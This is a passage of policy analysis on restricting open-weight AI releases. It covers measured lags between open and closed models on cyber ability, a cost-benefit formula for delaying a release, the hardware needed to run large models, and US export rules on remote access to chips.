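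Leaks are a problem even for developers that obey the rules. If someone steals Alder 2 and posts it, the government faces the same problem it had with Alder. Review can add to this risk by giving more people access. If ten organizations each held the weights and independently had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. Testers can often avoid this added risk by using the model on the developer's servers instead of receiving a copy.

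The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they protect unpublished weights, and all frontier developers to report a theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. A report could warn likely victims, but it would not bring the files back. The possibility of theft weakens the case for relying on review alone, but review would still be useful because developers release most open-weight models by choice.

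Smaller companies worry instead that government review will favour the companies already ahead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that some fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have official approval. Open developers are exempt from the review but can't easily get the same endorsement. They were also largely absent when officials previewed the rules, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

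Others see the exemption as an advantage for open developers, who can release models without waiting. Both effects are possible and may matter to different customers. A bank might pay for a reviewed model, while a start-up might use the newest free one. Nobody has published evidence of which effect is larger.

Letting open developers volunteer for the same tests would remove part of the disadvantage, provided the government published the procedure and tested small companies' models as quickly as those of large companies. A compulsory review would need more protection against favouritism, because officials could delay one company's model while a rival's went on sale. The FRONTIER Act reduces the burden by limiting audits and outside verifiers to larger companies. That would help small laboratories compete, but it would mean less outside checking of releases that nobody could take back.

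## How long a restriction lasts, and what control of chips adds

If the government keeps Alder 2 private, its abilities stay out of public hands only until another developer publishes weights that are just as good. A year would give banks and hospitals time to fix their software, but if it takes only six weeks, Alder 2's developer has lost sales and everyone else has gained very little time.

Researchers usually estimate how long a restriction will last by measuring the *lag* between the first closed model with an ability and the first open-weight model that matches it. Control of chips can make a restriction last somewhat longer in practice by limiting how many people have the hardware to run the open model.

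### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that called for ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, the best open model tested, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

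The testers also ran a simulated attack called The Last Ones, in which a model must complete 32 steps to break through a company network of about 20 machines. They estimate that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

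CAISI, the American testing centre, independently reached similar results. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks but in general ability matched only OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

A later estimate, from the research group Epoch AI, is longer. Epoch AI combines the results of different cyber tests into one score. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so this does not prove that the gap widened. But closed models had improved sharply in April, and AISI had warned that its July figure could not be used to predict how soon open models would match that improvement.

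Open models have trailed closed models in general ability by an average of four months since January, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can.

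*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures, based on a general index designed for comparing models over time. For each open model, Raschka counts back from the day its weights came out to the first day that a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4 with a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, the same open model was 93 days behind.

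The gap between the leading open model and the closed model it matched grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so the increase from 64 to 93 days does not mean that anything got worse. The gap at release is the useful figure for judging how long a restriction lasts, because it measures how long only closed models had an ability.

Raschka also lists Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, as 175 days behind at its release on December 1, when it matched a score that Fable 5 had reached on June 9. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had already passed that score on November 4, after 148 days, so the 175-day figure overstates how long the world had to wait. A restriction on American developers alone would have lost its effect when Kimi appeared.

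| Who measured | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Average of the best models | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

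All of these figures depend heavily on the choice of tests. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the closed models of July 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which averages four benchmarks, treats the same release as the point when open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was more than a year old by then.

Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot see, and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. If that is right, a measured lag of four months is really closer to eight. The post also says that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and faulty hosting can lower a model's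 score.

The lag is also too unsteady to extrapolate. Dborin's *Prediction* used a similar measure to forecast that an open model at the frontier would come out on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model three months behind the frontier.

### When the next open model arrives

Open models' lag behind closed models indicates how long the abilities of a closed model stay exclusive, such as those of Fable, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. Alder 2 is different because its developer wants to publish it. If Alder 2 is no better than other open models, a rival may publish an equally capable one within weeks.

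Twice in the summer of 2026, a more capable open model overtook a recent one within about six weeks. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 41 days later, on July 27. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 also scored 32% on a test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 overtook K3 after another 39 days. If a government had somehow blocked GLM-5.2 or K3, people would still have had a more capable open model about six weeks later.

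But open models can take longer to gain a particular dangerous skill than an average score indicates. The most serious result in the exploit test is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker take control of the target. K3 did not achieve it on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on 20. Anyone who wanted that skill in an open model had to wait at least until September.

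### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

The joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China uses GLM-5.3 as evidence that the wait for a comparable model is now short. Its foreword cites "an American frontier AI developer", which found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months before. The committees conclude that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity.

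The developer was almost certainly Anthropic. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published the company's comparison of the two models in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. They write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has "strong capabilities" for building exploits from start to finish without human help. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, uses "nears", which is slightly weaker than the committees' "comparable".

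The five-month figure is accurate. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the announcement of Mythos Preview to April 7, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 150 days later, on September 4. But that comparison concerns one skill, exploits, while Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months covers a range of cyber tests. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was February or early March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two results can both be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at exploits and somewhat weaker at the other skills tested.

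Anthropic knows Mythos Preview better than anyone, but it also sells closed models and benefits if customers see open ones as dangerous. In its most striking result, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. That difference reflects the models' safeguards more than their skill at cyber work. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber work.

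The five months had some value. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted security teams, through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these teams found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Uren (2026) had argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that the progress of open models made the question of limiting access irrelevant. That argument seems right if the aim was to keep such abilities from criminals permanently, but it is less convincing if the aim was to give defenders a head start.

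A head start helps only if the fixes reach users in time. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave the model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. A published fix shows where the flaw is, and the model turned these into working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

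### Whether a delay is worth its cost

A short calculation shows when it makes sense to hold back a model for testing. Suppose the test takes *d* months and the public loses a benefit of *B* for each month without the model. There is a chance *p* that the test finds a serious danger, in which case the developer keeps the weights private. That prevents harm of *H* a month, but only for the *L* months until equivalent weights appear elsewhere. The test is worth doing if

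*p* × *H* × *L* > *d* × *B*.

For Alder 2, assume that the test takes one month, the lost benefit is $10 million a month, a dangerous model would do $100 million of harm a month, and there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. These numbers are invented to show how much depends on *L*. The first row uses the interval of about 40 days between the summer's open releases.

| Months until an equal model appears (*L*) | Expected harm avoided | Benefit lost | Chance of danger needed to justify the test |
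|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | $2.6 million | $10 million | 7.7% |
| 3 | $6 million | $10 million | 3.3% |
| 12 | $24 million | $10 million | 0.8% |

For the same model and test, the answer is no if *L* is 3 months and yes if it is 12 months. For Alder itself, *L* is zero because equivalent weights are already public.

The formula leaves out some costs. If the test finds a danger, the public loses the model's benefits until an equal one appears, not just for the month of testing. With *L* at 12, this raises the expected cost from $10 million to about $12.2 million, still well below $24 million. Tests also miss some dangerous models. If this one caught only half of them, the harm avoided would fall to $12 million and the decision would be very close.

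A more serious omission is that a developer can end a delay at any time but can never undo a release. Suppose *L* seems equally likely to be 3 or 12 months. The average of 7.5 months gives an expected $15 million of harm avoided, which favours the test. Waiting also lets the developer learn which figure is right. If a rival publishes an equal model in the second week, the developer can release Alder 2 the next day and has lost very little by waiting. If it publishes first and then finds that no rival is close, it cannot withdraw the model.

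The formula also treats *L* as fixed, although it partly depends on what developers and governments decide. If every company expects its rivals to publish within six weeks, each will conclude that testing is pointless and publish too. Companies that agreed to wait together would each face a much larger *L*, which is the best argument for the kind of cooperation between the United States and China that MacCarthy suggested. Average monthly harm can also mislead, because the main worry about a model that helps with pathogens is one rare disaster, which might happen in the first month or never.

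In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because it considered the model highly capable of finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai did the testing with selected security partners. The weights came out three weeks after the announcement.

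With the illustrative figures above, two weeks of testing would cost about $5 million. Even if a rival were only 40 days away, a 4% chance that the model was dangerous would be enough to justify the testing, and Z.ai itself had announced that it was. But a test prevents harm only if a bad result changes what the developer does. Anthropic easily got past the safeguards, which suggests that the delay did not change enough.

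### The hardware that Kimi K3 needs

An open release fully ends a restriction only for people who can run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, a figure the investor Tunguz also gives. Stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A computer has to keep them in the fast memory attached to its AI chips to answer at a useful speed.

An Nvidia H100, a common chip in data centres, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, and a standard server holds eight chips, for a total of 640 gigabytes. K3 therefore needs three such servers. The model uses the leftover space for the additional memory that each conversation it handles requires.

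| Memory per chip | Memory per eight-chip server | Servers for K3 at 4 bits (1.4 terabytes) | Servers for K3 at 8 bits (2.8 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 gigabytes | 640 gigabytes | 3 | 5 |
| 141 gigabytes | 1,128 gigabytes | 2 | 3 |
| 288 gigabytes | 2,304 gigabytes | 1 | 2 |

Hardware like this costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and uses a lot of electricity, so K3 usually runs in data centres. A government can find the owners of those data centres, and the owners have something to lose, including their supply of new chips.

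Someone willing to wait could run K3 on much less hardware by storing the weights on a few consumer drives and reading them as needed. Most very large models use only part of their weights for each token. If K3 used 2%, the computer would have to read 28 gigabytes per token, which takes four seconds on a fast drive that reads 7 gigabytes per second. That is tolerable for a short question. But AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, which would take more than 12 years at that speed. The real time would be shorter because a computer can process many input tokens together, but a long automated attack would still be impractical.

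But an attacker has little reason to buy servers, because renting time on them is cheap. AISI estimated that a full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. An attacker needs only a tiny share of one server's time, which a criminal could rent with a stolen credit card. Control over large models therefore depends less on the price of hardware than on whether the hardware's owners know who their customers are.

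Small models that run on a laptop avoid even this check, and a dangerous model doesn't have to be enormous. GLM-5.3 is better than K3 at cyberattacks, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of K3's. If that figure is right, GLM-5.3 takes up 160 gigabytes at 4 bits and easily fits on a single server.

### The November rule on remote access to chips

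Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese customer chips that required a licence to ship to China.

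The rule that took effect on November 19 closes much of this gap by controlling the chips, without declaring remote access an export. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case and has exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

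"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the chips can be in one data centre or spread over several linked ones, so an operator cannot avoid the rule just by dividing a customer's work between two connected buildings.

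Seven hundred and fifty H100s could run about 31 copies of K3 at once, so a Chinese company could rent enough hardware to serve a fair number of users abroad and stay below the threshold. The rule is aimed at training new models and at very large services, and does not restrict a French or American company that runs K3 for its own customers.

The rule covers chips that left the United States years ago. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully for local customers and later starts renting a large share of them to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. The rule also still covers chips that have been built into a foreign-made machine.

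Data centres that were already serving such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could stop them from buying American chips for their next expansion.

This restriction is retrospective but mostly not retroactive. BIS is telling a Malaysian data centre what it must do to keep renting out chips in 2027, not fining it for renting them out in 2025. Georgia similarly told Samuels that he could no longer keep his whisky. BIS can do this because the rental service is ongoing and because each chip is a physical object whose owner will need more chips. People who hold a published copy of Alder do not need more copies or anything else from BIS.

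One part of the rule may apply further back in time. Morrison Foerster describes BIS as making "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS tried to punish an operator for access that it had advised was outside the EAR, the operator would have a strong argument under *Bowen*, which held that an agency needs express permission from Congress to make a retroactive rule.

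BIS could in principle copy this design for a model. A rule might require a licence for advanced chips abroad if their owner used them to run Alder for customers. Because the rule would apply to the chips, it would affect copies already in circulation without anyone having to find the files. But an operator that rents out empty machines often does not know what its customers run, and a rule that applies only to operators with "knowledge" would give it a reason not to ask.

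### Smuggling, smaller models and lawful users

Running K3 despite chip controls would take far fewer smuggled chips than training its successor. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the $160 million smuggling network that Gomes cited would have moved about 5,300 chips. That is a modest number for training a leading model but enough to run more than 200 copies of K3. BIS evidently expects more smuggling, because the November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on.

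Political choices can also weaken the controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on sending certain chips to China and Macau. Officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they will refuse it. Ten months later, BIS tightened the rules on renting chips elsewhere.

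Even controls that work perfectly become less effective at restricting a given ability as models become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the best closed models within a year or less. If a large open model catches up after four to seven months and a small one after twelve, control of data centres matters for only the five to eight months in between. The estimate is more than a year old and concerns general ability, so the interval for cyberattacks could be quite different.

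Prices also suggest that DeepSeek V4-Pro needs much less hardware than Opus 4.5 to do the same work. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro, which came out five months later. Some of that difference is profit margin, but margin probably doesn't explain a 45-fold gap.

Chip controls may do more by delaying the next open model than by limiting who can run the current one. In the calculation for Alder 2, each extra month before a rival appears adds $2 million to the harm avoided. *L* could grow if the November rule makes it harder for Moonshot or Z.ai to rent computing power for training, but it is much too early to know. Earlier controls on selling chips to China did not stop Moonshot from developing Kimi K3, though a White House official alleged that the company had used banned chips. If it did, better enforcement might have delayed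 the model.

These controls burden lawful users whether or not they work. Data centres have to identify their customers' direct and indirect owners, and may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese companies from the rest. The student in Jakarta can still run a small model on a laptop. But a supplier now needs a licence to send the student's university a server with advanced chips, while an American cloud company can install the same server in Jakarta without a licence if the supplier files the required reports. The university may therefore rent from the American company, which would make its work easier for Washington to monitor and cut off.
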